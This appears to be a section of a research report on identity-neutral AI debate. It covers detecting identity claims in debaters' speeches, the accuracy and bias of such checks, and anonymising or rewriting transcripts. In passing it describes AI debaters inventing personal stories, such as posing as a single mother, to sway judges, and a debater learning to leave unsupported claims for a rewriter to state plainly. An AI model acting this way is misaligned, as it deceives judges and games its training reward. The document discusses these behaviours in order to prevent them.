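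In *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, Griffin discusses the theory that jurors make sense of testimony by organising it into competing stories. Griffin argues that this theory is incomplete because trials also use other forms of inquiry to reach the truth. If debate judges think in stories too, a debater who supplies only numbers leaves them to imagine the people involved, perhaps wrongly.

The weakness of this remedy is that a debater who wants to win will describe the father who lost everything and imply that his case is typical. The organiser could require each debater to say where the case comes from, or that it is hypothetical, and roughly what share of claimants fare as badly. The opponent could then challenge that figure, for example by arguing that one claimant in fifty, not one in seven, ends up like the father.

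## Can software detect identity signals?

An identity check is software that reads a speech and flags identity claims or identity signals. It can catch most explicit claims, such as "as a single mother", but it is less reliable with hints. When few speeches break the rule, most of those it flags may not have broken it. Nobody appears to have published a test of an identity check on AI debates, so the accuracy figures below come from related tasks, such as finding personal details in conversations with chatbots.

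A designer could build the check from a list of patterns, a trained classifier or a language model that follows written instructions.

### Matching patterns

The simplest check searches for fixed wording. The designer lists patterns such as "speaking as a", "when I was", "we" followed by the name of a group, and "as a" followed by a kind of person. Software then flags any match in each speech.

The check would flag "As a single mother who waited nine months, and a lifelong Democrat, I know what delay does" at the fourth word. But it would miss "Nine months I sat by that letterbox with my daughter", which makes much the same claim in words that aren't on the list. It would also miss "Anyone who has queued at the housing office with a toddler knows what delay does", which contains no first-person words.

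The check would also flag some permitted speeches. "As a single mother has no second income, she can lose her flat if a payment is late" matches "as a single mother", though the speaker is describing single mothers without claiming to be one. The quotation "One claimant told the city's inquiry, 'I waited nine months and lost my flat'" would match a search for "I waited". The designer could have the software skip anything in quotation marks, but a debater could then put its own invented story inside them.

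Software could not reliably detect identity signals by searching for "I" and "my" alone. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) found first-person pronouns in more than half of the messages from each of four chatbots. Debaters also need these words for ordinary phrases like "my opponent" and "I disagree".

Pattern matching is still worth having. It costs almost nothing, gives the same answer every time, and shows exactly which words caused the flag.

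### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from examples instead of a list. People label each speech in a set as either a breach or permitted, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its predictions mostly match the labels. The classifier then estimates the probability that a new speech is a breach, and flags the speech if that probability exceeds a threshold set by the designer. A lower threshold catches more breaches but also wrongly flags more permitted speeches, which are called false positives.

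*Dialoging Resonance* (2021) describes a classifier of this kind, which rated how much people disclosed about themselves to a chatbot. The researchers trained it on 800 examples. It read the chatbot's previous message along with the user's reply, because the same reply can disclose more or less depending on that message. Its precision, the share of its labels that were right, was 78.8%. Its recall, the share of true cases it found, was 80.5%. Both figures are averages across levels of disclosure. Adding handwritten rules for the easy cases raised precision to 80.4% and recall to 83.2%, so combining a classifier with such rules has some benefit.

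A classifier might catch "Nine months I sat by that letterbox" because it resembles other stories about waiting. It would be less reliable on claims unlike its training examples. If all the training speeches came from debaters posing as people, it might miss "in the trial, I decided 4,000 claims", which the middle version of the rule forbids. The organiser also can't tell from a probability alone which words broke the rule.

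Classifiers often do badly on kinds of text they weren't trained on. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) tested a model that scores partisanship from 1,000 two-word phrases typical of one party or the other in the US Congress. It predicted well for members of Congress left out of training, with a correlation of 0.849, but the same phrases worked poorly on television news.

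Detectors of personal disclosure may have a similar problem. Dou and colleagues published one in 2024, but Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, built their own for chatbot conversations because existing detectors were often trained on Reddit-style posts. Debate speeches differ from both posts and chatbot conversations, so a designer would probably need to label a new set of speeches.

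### Giving a language model a rubric

A language model can apply a written definition without special training. The designer writes a rubric explaining what counts as a breach and what doesn't, and the model checks each speech against it.

It helps to split the speech up first. *Tailored to you* (2026) used a rubric that instructed Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to break a text into separate pieces of information, then classify each as a feeling, an opinion, a personal experience or a fact. With a similar rubric, a model would split the single mother's sentence into "as a single mother", "who waited nine months", "a lifelong Democrat" and "I know what delay does". It could then report a breach of each of the three bans, along with the words responsible.

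Ibrahim and colleagues used rubrics to detect chatbots' claims to human traits, including a personal history. They gave three models from different companies a definition of each trait and examples of messages that didn't show it. Each model answered three times, and the researchers counted a trait as present if at least two of the three models found it. They left out examples that did show the trait because adding them had increased false positives in pilot tests.

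Their rubric limited the models to counting what the speaker claimed about itself, so they should not flag the quoted claimant. It also barred inferences beyond what the speaker explicitly stated, so they would not flag the remark about queuing with a toddler either. That is correct under the middle version of the rule but wrong under the broad version.

A designer enforcing the broad version would have to ask the model what a judge might infer. The model might then flag "A single parent has no second income to cover the rent" because it sounds like something a single parent would say.

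A detailed rubric helps software detect hints. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) tested how well language models find coded language, in which a writer conveys a meaning indirectly. Giving a model a written taxonomy of the techniques writers use raised the number of coded passages it found from 101 to 147 out of 257, but it still missed 110.

### How accurate are the checks?

In one of the most recent studies, Li and colleagues tested how well three models found personal disclosures, using 50 synthetic texts in which people had marked the disclosures.

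| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.6% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.3% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.6% | 79.3% |

GPT-5-mini found the most disclosures, but a third of what it reported was wrong. Optimising its instructions raised a combined score of precision and recall only slightly, from 70.7 to 72.5.

These were small, fast models. Li and colleagues say they couldn't afford the most capable ones, which would probably do better. An identity check is also easier in one respect, because it only has to decide whether a speech contains a breach, not find every one. The single mother's sentence makes three identity claims. If a check missed each claim one time in five, and the misses were independent, it would miss all three less than 1% of the time. A debater that makes a single, carefully worded claim is much harder to catch.

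The tests by Ibrahim and colleagues are closer to debate, since the speakers were AI systems claiming to be like people. To validate the models' labels, the researchers asked 37 people to rate 924 exchanges, with three raters per exchange. The raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a chatbot had claimed a personal history.

Such percentages can be misleading when a trait is rare, because raters who nearly always answer "absent" will nearly always agree. Researchers therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For references to a friendship or romance between the chatbot and the user, raters agreed 96% of the time, but alpha was only 0.10.

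Of the 13 traits people rated, they agreed most about personal history, but its alpha of 0.62 was still below the 0.67 that the researchers treat as the start of moderate agreement. Alpha for empathy was 0.11. People agree much more about whether a speaker has claimed a past than about the speaker's manner. Software can't match every reader's judgment of what counts as a breach if readers disagree with each other, which is another reason to prefer a rule about explicit claims.

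The models' combined labels for personal history had a precision of 0.91 when compared with the majority of human raters. That figure averages the precision of "present" and "absent" labels, weighted by how common each was, so the share of "present" labels that were correct could be lower. The researchers didn't report recall, and the three models they used are now old.

They also found that most traits first appeared after the opening exchange in more than half of cases. An organiser who checks only opening speeches would therefore probably miss many of them.

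Users of a check need an explanation as well as a score. In *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*, Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024) studied a disclosure detector with people who post online and concluded that such tools must account for context and explain the risks they find. An organiser who receives a flag would similarly want to see which words caused it and which ban they break.

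Software can also guess an author's identity when the author makes no explicit claim about it. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two language models could reliably identify people's politics from posts on Debate.org and Reddit, even when the discussion wasn't explicitly political. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers combined predictions from several posts by the same person. A speech can therefore comply with the middle version of the rule and still suggest a party affiliation.

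### Measuring leakage

Leakage is how much better than chance a reader can guess the identity a text suggests. Unlike a count of breaches, it measures how much a set of speeches reveals about identity, even if no sentence breaks a rule.

In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) developed a suitable measure for speeches in the US Congress. They define partisanship as the probability that an observer can expect to assign to a speaker's true party after hearing a single phrase. The observer knows how often each party uses each phrase, and starts out thinking that the speaker is equally likely to be a Republican or a Democrat.

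Let R(j) be the share of Republicans' phrases that are phrase j, and D(j) the same share for Democrats. After hearing phrase j, the observer's probability that the speaker is a Republican is

p(j) = R(j) / (R(j) + D(j))

and partisanship is

π = ½ Σ R(j) p(j) + ½ Σ D(j) (1 − p(j))

where Σ means adding up over all phrases. If both parties speak identically, π is 0.5. If they have no phrases in common, π is 1.

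Suppose there are only two phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax", and both name the same tax. Republicans say "death tax" 60% of the time and "estate tax" 40%. Democrats say "death tax" 20% of the time and "estate tax" 80%.

- After "death tax", the observer's probability of a Republican is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
- After "estate tax", it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33.
- If the speaker is a Republican, the observer gives the true party an average probability of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.58.
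- If the speaker is a Democrat, the average is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.58.

So π is 0.58, and leakage is about 8 percentage points above chance. The success rate of an observer who always names the likelier party is a different measure. That observer would correctly identify 60% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats, or 70% overall. Two leakage figures are comparable only if they use the same definition.

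A single phrase is weak evidence of a speaker's party, but a speech contains many phrases. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that the probability of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–75 and 57% in 1989–90, then rose to 73% by 2007–09. The increase came more from the parties using different words for the same topics than from their choosing different topics.

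The measure works for groups other than political parties. *The diminishing state of shared reality on US television news* (2023) uses it to estimate how easily an observer could tell which station a segment came from. A debate organiser could use it to compare speeches by debaters told to sound like tenants with speeches by debaters told to sound like landlords.

Applying it to debates would take care. Gentzkow and colleagues analysed 508,352 different phrases, many of them rare. When few people use a phrase, it may come mostly from one party by luck, and a simple calculation counts this as partisanship. Among other remedies, they judged each speaker's phrases using only what other speakers said. They also shuffled the party labels at random and recalculated, since a sound method should then give a result close to 50%. The problem would be severe with only a few hundred debate speeches,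 so an organiser should run the same shuffling test.

Another difficulty is that the two sides of a debate use different words because they argue for different things. A speech for more generous housing benefit will sound Democratic to many Americans, whoever wrote it. The organiser should therefore compare speeches on the same side of the same motion. Even in that comparison, some signals are part of the argument itself.

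An AI debater also belongs to no party, so there is no correct answer against which to check the software's guess. A researcher could create one by assigning each debater a party to imitate, as in the partisan role-play experiment with GPT-4.

### What can human judges guess?

The observer in the formula knows the frequency of every phrase, but a judge doesn't, so software may find differences that no judge would notice. Judges may also form an impression from a stereotype when the speech contains no real evidence, and an identity-neutral rule aims to prevent that impression.

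A classifier trained on speakers' real affiliations can miss the difference between what a speaker is and what they sound like. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) treats some of its classifier's mistakes as informative, because a politician may adopt the language of a coalition partner. If a Social Democrat sounds like a conservative, the label "conservative" is wrong about the speaker's party but may match the impression a listener would get. An identity check would be better trained on readers' judgments of what kind of person each speech suggests.

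One debate experiment asked its participants to guess each other's identities. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people to debate and judge questions about short stories, and hid their names during each debate. Afterwards, a feedback form asked "Do you know or can you guess who else was in this debate?" and offered a list of names for each role. Participants could see who the others were only after completing the form. The published analysis doesn't report how often the guesses were right.

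Even a high success rate would have been hard to interpret, because participants could have recognised a colleague's habits or known who was working that day. Twelve of the 19 were on the same university debate team, and participants often worked at the same set times and met regularly to discuss past debates. Recognising a colleague is also a different task from judging whether a stranger sounds like a single mother.

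There is little evidence on strangers' impressions, but readers in the role-play experiment named the intended party 46% of the time, not far above chance. A debate researcher could easily collect similar evidence by asking judges what kind of person each debater sounded like. The question should come after the verdict, because asking it earlier would encourage judges to think about identity. The form should offer "no impression" as an answer so that judges don't have to invent one.

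Michael and colleagues also noticed that a debater arguing for the wrong answer often took longer to write, so they withheld each debater's latest speech until both had finished. The delay was a clue to honesty rather than identity, but it shows that a judge can learn about a debater from things outside the text, which a check of the speeches alone will miss.

### Why most flags may be wrong

Suppose 2% of speeches break the rule, and a check catches 90% of breaches but also flags 5% of permitted speeches. Out of 10,000 speeches:

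- 200 break the rule, and the check flags 180 of them.
- 9,800 are permitted, and the check flags 490 of them.
- Of the 670 flagged speeches, 180 are breaches, or about 27%.

Nearly three-quarters of the speeches the check flags are permitted, although it classifies 95% of all speeches correctly. Permitted speeches far outnumber breaches, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than the breaches do.

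The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how often debaters break the rule. If identity claims were as common as in the undisclosed AI comments on Reddit (42.9%), about 93% of the same check's flags would be right. A check's flags therefore become less reliable as debaters learn to comply.

Personal disclosures can be much rarer than 2%. Li and colleagues searched 40,000 opening messages to chatbots and found 166 usable ones that contained a disclosure, or about 0.4%. They had excluded messages that were sexual or not in English, so the true share was somewhat higher. If 0.4% of speeches broke the rule, only about 7% of the check's flags would be correct.

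Reducing false positives helps more than catching the last few breaches. If the check caught every breach but still flagged 5% of permitted speeches, the share of its flags that were correct would rise from 27% to 29%. If it still caught 90% of breaches but flagged only 1% of permitted speeches, that share would rise to 65%.

A second check can have a similar effect. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, makes independent mistakes and is run on the 670 flagged speeches. It would flag 162 of the 180 breaches and only about 25 of the 490 permitted speeches, so 87% of the speeches flagged twice would be real breaches. Requiring both checks to flag a speech would raise the number of missed breaches from 20 to 38.

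Two models' mistakes won't be fully independent, because both may well misclassify the same sentence. Running the same model again would help even less. In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, each model's three answers to the same question agreed in the vast majority of cases. A pattern list followed by a rubric, or a rubric followed by a person, should do better because the two methods fail for different reasons. A person could review 670 speeches in a few days, but couldn't keep up with the flags from thousands of training speeches every day.

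Unreliable flags can still give a good estimate of how often debaters break the rule. In the original example, the check flags 6.7% of speeches. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the 90% detection rate and the false positive rate gives (6.7 − 5) / 85, or 2%, which is the true rate. But the organiser has to know the false positive rate precisely, because one who believed it was 6% would calculate a breach rate of only 0.8%.

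The estimate can show whether a new instruction to debaters has reduced identity claims, but it is of little use for deciding whom to penalise because it doesn't identify which speeches contained those claims.

### Do the errors fall evenly?

A check may have a tolerable average error rate and still treat one side unfairly. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) reports that a phrase-based party classifier correctly labelled 64% of 182,943 speeches in Congress, but it labelled 42% of Democratic speeches as Republican and only 29% of Republican speeches as Democratic. An organiser who used it to flag Republican-sounding speeches would also flag many Democrats. Moving the threshold could make the two error rates more equal, but it wouldn't make the classifier accurate.

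In the housing-benefit debate, the side opposing the AI system might rely on quotations from people the system had wrongly refused, while its opponents mostly cited waiting times. A pattern list that mishandled quotations might then flag 8% of permitted speeches from the side opposing the system and 2% from the other side. The average would still be 5%, but the side opposing the system would receive four times as many false flags for making a legitimate argument.

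Dialect could cause errors too, though the evidence is weaker. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues report accuracy by dialect. But Gentzkow and colleagues had to adjust for region when measuring partisanship, because people in different parts of the United States tend to use different phrases and belong to different parties. Without this adjustment, a classifier could learn to treat a Southern expression as a sign of Republican loyalty.

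AI debaters usually write standard English, so dialect would matter mainly for quoted witnesses and any human debaters. A pattern list containing "I have been waiting" would miss "I been waiting nine months". A classifier might flag a witness's dialect as an identity signal even when the debater quoted the witness properly.

An organiser can test for both problems with matched speeches. One set would contain permitted speeches that differ only in dialect or in the side they take, to compare false positives. The other would contain breaches that differ only in the identity claimed, such as "as a lifelong Democrat" and "as a lifelong Republican", to compare how many the check catches. With 500 permitted speeches on each side and an average false positive rate of 5%, 40 flags against 10 would be clear evidence of bias, but 28 against 22 could easily be chance.

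## Can transcripts be rewritten in a neutral style?

An organiser can edit speeches before the judge reads them, instead of flagging those that break the rule. The organiser can remove labels that identify the speaker or delete identity claims from the text. The most thorough method is neutral rewriting, in which a separate model restates each speech in an impersonal style. Nobody appears to have published a test of neutral rewriting in AI debate, but researchers have tested methods similar to all three.

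Suppose a debater in the housing-benefit debate submits this speech under the name "Tenant":

"As a single mother who waited nine months, I know what delay does. My landlord didn't care whose fault it was. The city's figures suggest that one claim in seven takes more than six months, and an AI system could probably decide most of those within days."

| Method | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Remove the label | The same speech, under "Debater 1" |
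| Delete identity claims | "My landlord didn't care whose fault it was. The city's figures suggest that one claim in seven takes more than six months, and an AI system could probably decide most of those within days." |
| Restate the speech | "Rent remains due whoever causes a delay. The city's figures suggest that one claim in seven takes more than six months. An AI system could probably decide most of these within days." |

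Removing the label barely helps here, because the first sentence still presents the debater as a single mother. Deleting that sentence leaves "my landlord", which implies that the debater is a tenant. The restated speech has neither problem, but the rewriter had to guess what general point the debater was making with the remark about the landlord.

### Removing speaker labels

The best evidence on labels comes from *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). It studies a different kind of debate, in which several AI models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. There is no judge, and the majority's final answer wins. The prompts normally label each earlier answer as the model's own or a peer's. Choi and colleagues removed these labels and measured how the revisions changed.

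They define two quantities for cases where a model and its peer have just disagreed:

- Conformity is the probability that the model switches to the peer's previous answer.
- Obstinacy is the probability that the model repeats its own previous answer.

If conformity exceeds obstinacy, the model may be deferring to its peer, or it may have already suspected that the peer's answer was right. To separate these explanations, Choi and colleagues represent the model's belief in each possible answer as a number, α. The model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its number. When it reads the two previous answers, it adds a weight w to the number for each. If T is the total of all the numbers after this update, then

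conformity = (α_peer + w_peer) / T

obstinacy = (α_own + w_own) / T

gap = conformity − obstinacy = ((α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)) / T

The difference between the α terms reflects what the model already believed. The difference between the weights reflects whose answer it was.

For example, suppose there are only two possible answers. The model's belief is 3 in its own answer and 2 in the peer's, but it gives its own answer a weight of 1 and the peer's a weight of 3. T is 9, so conformity is 5/9, obstinacy is 4/9, and the gap is +1/9. The model now leans toward the peer's answer, although it first believed its own more strongly.

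Without labels, the model can't tell which answer was its own, so the two weights should be equal. If both are 2, conformity is 4/9, obstinacy is 5/9, and the gap is −1/9. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them, which is 2/9 here. A positive coefficient means the labels made the model defer to its peer, and a negative one means they made it favour itself. The subtraction isolates the effect of identity only if removing the labels leaves the total weight unchanged, as it does in this example (4 both times).

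The effect could be very large. On medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, the open model Qwen-32B scored 0.800 for conformity and 0.192 for obstinacy, a gap of 0.608. Removing the labels cut the gap to 0.024. Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions, and 18 of the 20 coefficients were positive, so models mostly deferred to their peers.

On the medical questions, removing the labels also made Qwen-32B 64.3% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one. But it made the model 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer after seeing a right one.

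Removing the labels doesn't always produce equal treatment. In theory, the gap between copies of the same model should then average zero. But on the medical questions, Llama-8B's gap went from +0.151 to −0.157, which means it began to favour its own answers. It may have recognised its own wording, or found its own reasoning more convincing for some other reason.

These labels distinguished "self" from "peer", not social groups. The results show that a bare label can greatly change how a model treats an argument, but not that an AI judge would favour a single mother or a Democrat. Removing labels would also achieve little in most AI debates, where judges already see only "Debater 1" and "Debater 2". Judges need such labels to follow who is answering whom.

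### Deleting identity claims

Prosecutors' offices have tried something close to deletion in real charging decisions. In the United States, prosecutors often decide whether to charge a suspect largely by reading a police report, and the suspect's race might influence that decision. For *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) built software that masks race, names, hair and eye colour, and locations in these reports. The software replaces each name with a role, so "Lucy Johnson" becomes "Victim 1" throughout, and the prosecutor can still follow who did what.

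A debate organiser could replace a phrase such as "As a single mother who waited nine months" with a note that an identity claim has been removed. This is more open than deleting the phrase silently, but the judge learns that the debater broke the rule and may try to guess what the claim was.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues measured how easily a reader could still guess whether a suspect was Black. They used AUC, which is the probability that, given one random case with a Black suspect and one without, the reader rates the first as more likely to involve a Black suspect. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect knowledge scores 1. A model with access to the full file scored 0.92. A member of the research team who read the masked reports scored 0.65 or 0.70, depending on the task, close to the 0.63 that a model scored from the alleged crime alone. A model reading the masked reports scored 0.75, so they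 still contained some clues that this reader missed.

In 30 reports that a person had also masked by hand, the software masked 97% of what it should have, and 93% of its masks were correct.

Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to do a race-blind first review of cases, as guidelines from the California Attorney General (2024) explain. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested a newer masking program that prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. At first the program failed often, partly because it overlooked police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. After the team fixed the errors they found, the failure rate was far lower, but 3.3% of the masked reports in their sample still contained something the law requires prosecutors to remove.

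The larger problem is that the law allows some racial clues to remain. Walia and colleagues had an AI model score the racial clues in 1,445 reports, then calculated how well those clues predicted whether the suspect was white.

| Information available | AUC within a county |
|---|---|
| Unmasked report | 0.821 |
| Report without the details the law covers | 0.702 |
| Report also without locations and further physical details | 0.627 |
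| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

Full compliance with the law therefore removes only about 41% of the predictive advantage an unmasked report has over the basic facts. Like the middle version of an identity-neutral rule, the law mainly covers explicit statements. The program's further masking removes 43% of the remaining advantage. These figures assume that the software never misses anything, so masked reports would reveal slightly more in practice. Experienced prosecutors might also be better or worse at guessing than the AI model.

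Hiding a signal doesn't change decisions if the signal wasn't affecting them. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' 2019–20 pilot, masking race made no clear difference to how often prosecutors charged suspects of any race, but the researchers had found little sign of racial bias in that office beforehand. Walia and colleagues have since finished a randomised trial but have not reported its results.

### Restating the whole speech

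Research on anonymising text comes closest to neutral rewriting. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to guess personal details about an author, such as age, sex and location, and to explain which clues it used. A second model then edits those clues. The process repeats until the first model can no longer infer anything or the models reach a fixed number of rounds.

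GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the personal details from real Reddit comments, 66.3% after a commercial tool masked the text, and 41.6% after five rounds of editing. The edits also gradually changed the text's meaning. In a separate test, people rated how well the meaning had survived at 0.79 out of 1 after one round and 0.67 after three.

The guesser could still infer some details from the subject matter. When a writer discussed shades of lipstick, the guesser inferred that she was a woman even after the editor had removed every explicit reference to her sex. The content of an argument can reveal a debater's identity in the same way, and changing the style won't prevent that.

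In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to do the guessing and editing itself, and compared it with earlier methods on 723 synthetic comments. Another model, GLM-5, tried to guess the commenters' details and scored how well the rewrites kept the original meaning and avoided invented content.

| Version of the text | Details guessed correctly | Meaning kept | Freedom from invention |
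|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 53.8% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Staab and colleagues' method, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Ordinary paraphrasing hid little of the debaters' identities and still added invented content. Methods that hid more also lost more of the meaning, and the rewrites that hid the most kept less than half of it, as scored by GLM-5. A debate organiser could hardly accept that loss to prevent an effect of a few verdicts in 100. These percentages also don't subtract what a reader would get right by chance, so they don't measure leakage.

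GRASP was not tested on political views, but in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to polish texts by members of the US Congress. They then tested how well classifiers could predict each author's party, using a score that combines precision and recall. The score fell from 0.664 on the original texts to 0.591 on the rewrites. Random guessing would score 0.490, so rewriting removed about 42% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. The true loss may be smaller, because the classifiers were trained only on original texts, and one trained on rewrites might pick up other clues.

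A rewriter can hide much more if it is allowed to mislead. *IncogniText* (2024) reports that rewriting text to suggest a false identity cut leaked personal details by more than 90%. This may suit a person hiding from surveillance, but in a debate it would replace one invented identity with another, such as a single mother with a retired man.

The instructions in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) are a better template, because they let the rewriter make personal details more general but not invent new ones. The rewriter may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I". A debate rewriter would have to remove the partner altogether, since "my partner and I" still implies that the debater has a personal life.

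### How rewriting could damage a debate

Sourati and colleagues used software that compares whole texts and found that rewrites were usually very similar in meaning to the originals. Such a comparison can miss the loss of a single word that matters to an argument, such as "probably".

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether models change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. Five models paraphrased findings from scientific papers, and 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases, depending on the model, expressed more or less certainty than the original. In a broader set of rewriting tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the same certainty reduced the average share of paraphrases that changed certainty only from 50.6% to 40.1%. An AI model compared the paraphrases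 with the originals, and people who compared some of the same pairs often disagreed with one another, so the exact rates are uncertain.

In the housing-benefit speech, a rewrite might change "could probably decide most of those within days" to "would decide most of those within days". The opponent could then win by refuting a claim the debater never made. If the opponent didn't challenge the claim, the judge might believe something the evidence doesn't support.

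A model asked to correct only the grammar can still change an argument. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. A Claude Haiku model's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped "perhaps", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The edit had reversed the student's reason, so the argument contradicted itself.

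A rewriter may also help one side more than the other. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' edits moved the essays in a common direction, while students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. In their examples, the edited essays became more neutral or more positive about self-driving cars. The housing-benefit motion is also about whether to trust a machine with a human task, so a rewriter with a similar tendency would help the side in favour.

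Polishing could also remove a difference in clarity that the judge ought to see. If one debater explains its argument clearly and the other doesn't, the rewriter will probably improve the unclear speech more. In training, the unclear debater would then be rewarded for a speech it didn't really write. It might even learn to hint at a claim it can't support and leave the rewriter to state it plainly.

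Rewriting may also drop some of a debater's reasons. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that a model's rewrites of arguments contained far fewer premises (statements offered to support a conclusion). This was partly because the model merged sentences, so some of the missing premises may have survived inside longer ones. But a side that relied on several modest reasons could still lose more than a side with one striking reason.

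Rewriting is especially likely to distort testimony. According to *Voice Under Revision* (2026), when models rewrite personal narratives, they use fewer first-person words and replace explicit reasoning with more abstract interpretation. If a claimant explains how her lost documents caused a delay and a rewriter reduces this to "administrative difficulties", the judge won't learn how the delay happened.

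The opposite problem arises when the story is invented, as when an AI debater says "I waited nine months and lost my flat". Changing this to "some claimants lose their homes after waiting nine months" makes fiction look like a finding. This is less of a problem for anonymisers, because people who write ordinary posts have usually had the experiences they describe. A debate rewriter should delete such a story unless the debater supplies a source for the general claim.

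Rewriting can also remove the claim that a rebuttal answers. Suppose a debater mentions its landlord and the opponent replies, "My opponent has never had a landlord." Once the rewriter has removed the mention of the landlord, the reply makes no sense, and the judge may count it as a mistake. If the organiser deletes the reply too, the opponent has wasted some of its limited words, while the first debater loses nothing. The organiser can avoid both problems by rewriting each speech before the opponent sees it, although this slows the debate down.

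### Safeguards

The safest rewriter changes only what it has to. Walia and colleagues' program rejects a rewrite and tries again if more than about 10% of the characters have changed, not counting the expected masks. This catches extensive rewriting but misses small edits that reverse a claim, such as dropping the word "not". A separate model should therefore list the claims in both versions and compare how certain each one sounds. Belem and colleagues suggest a similar check against the original.

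The rewriter should leave verified quotations alone. Walia and colleagues recommend leaving a victim's African-American Vernacular English as it is, even though it may reveal race, because the prosecutor needs an unaltered account of the facts. A judge weighing a claimant's testimony also needs an unaltered account.

Both debaters can help check the rewrite. The debater who wrote the speech knows what it meant and will object if the rewrite weakens it, but has no reason to object if a doubtful claim now sounds certain. The opponent has the opposite incentive. Both should therefore see the original and the rewrite, and either should be able to challenge a specific change. If they still disagree after a second rewrite, the organiser can use the original speech with only its identity claims deleted.

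Every speech should go through the same rewriter, even if it already complies with the rule, because otherwise the difference in style would show the judge which debater had broken it. To test whether the rewriter helps one side, the organiser can take debates without identity claims and show the originals to some judges and the rewrites to others. With 400 verdicts on each version, a rise in one side's share of the verdicts from 50% to 60% would be clear evidence that the rewriter helps that side, but a rise to 54% could easily be chance.

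Another check comes from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' charging procedure, in which a prosecutor records a provisional decision based on the masked report, then reads the full file and must explain any change of mind. In the pilot, the final decision differed from the provisional one in 144 of 416 cases. The full file also contained new evidence such as photographs and video, so these changes don't show that race influenced the decisions. In a debate, the original speeches would add only the identity claims and the debaters' own wording, so a changed verdict would be better evidence that one of these had influenced the judge. An organiser could run this check on a sample of debates and always use the verdict on the rewritten transcript as the reward in training.

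### Is any style neutral?

A rewriter that preserved every claim would still have to write in some style, and readers may associate that style with a particular kind of person. Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting made classifiers more likely to label authors as older, male and Democratic. Many texts by Republicans looked Democratic afterwards, although the instructions asked only for neutral changes such as rephrasing or correcting grammar.

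The models were old, including GPT-3.5, and classifiers may detect patterns that people don't. But readers in the partisan role-play experiment showed a similar tendency. They attributed GPT-4's messages to a Democrat more often than to a Republican even when the researchers had assigned it no role.

The default style may also sound American. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested software that identifies a writer's native language or dialect from an academic abstract. After models rewrote the abstracts, the software recognised more of the American writers than before, but as few as 11% of the British ones. A supposedly neutral debater might therefore sound to some judges like an older American Democrat.

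A more realistic aim is to give both debaters the same style. This removes most but not all of the advantage one could gain over the other. A debater that sounds like a Democrat may seem predictable when arguing for more generous housing benefit, and unusually candid when arguing against it. An organiser could choose one of several plain styles at random for each debate, so that no single style consistently favoured one side, and check whether verdicts varied with the style.

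An impersonal style may also change how much judges trust what they read. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information in a more or less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

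This is a limited reason to prefer an impersonal style. Every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether a less conversational chatbot would help people tell true claims from false ones or just make them doubt both. The experiment also had no opponent to point out the errors. An impersonal voice might gain trust in a different way, because many people assume machines are more objective than humans.

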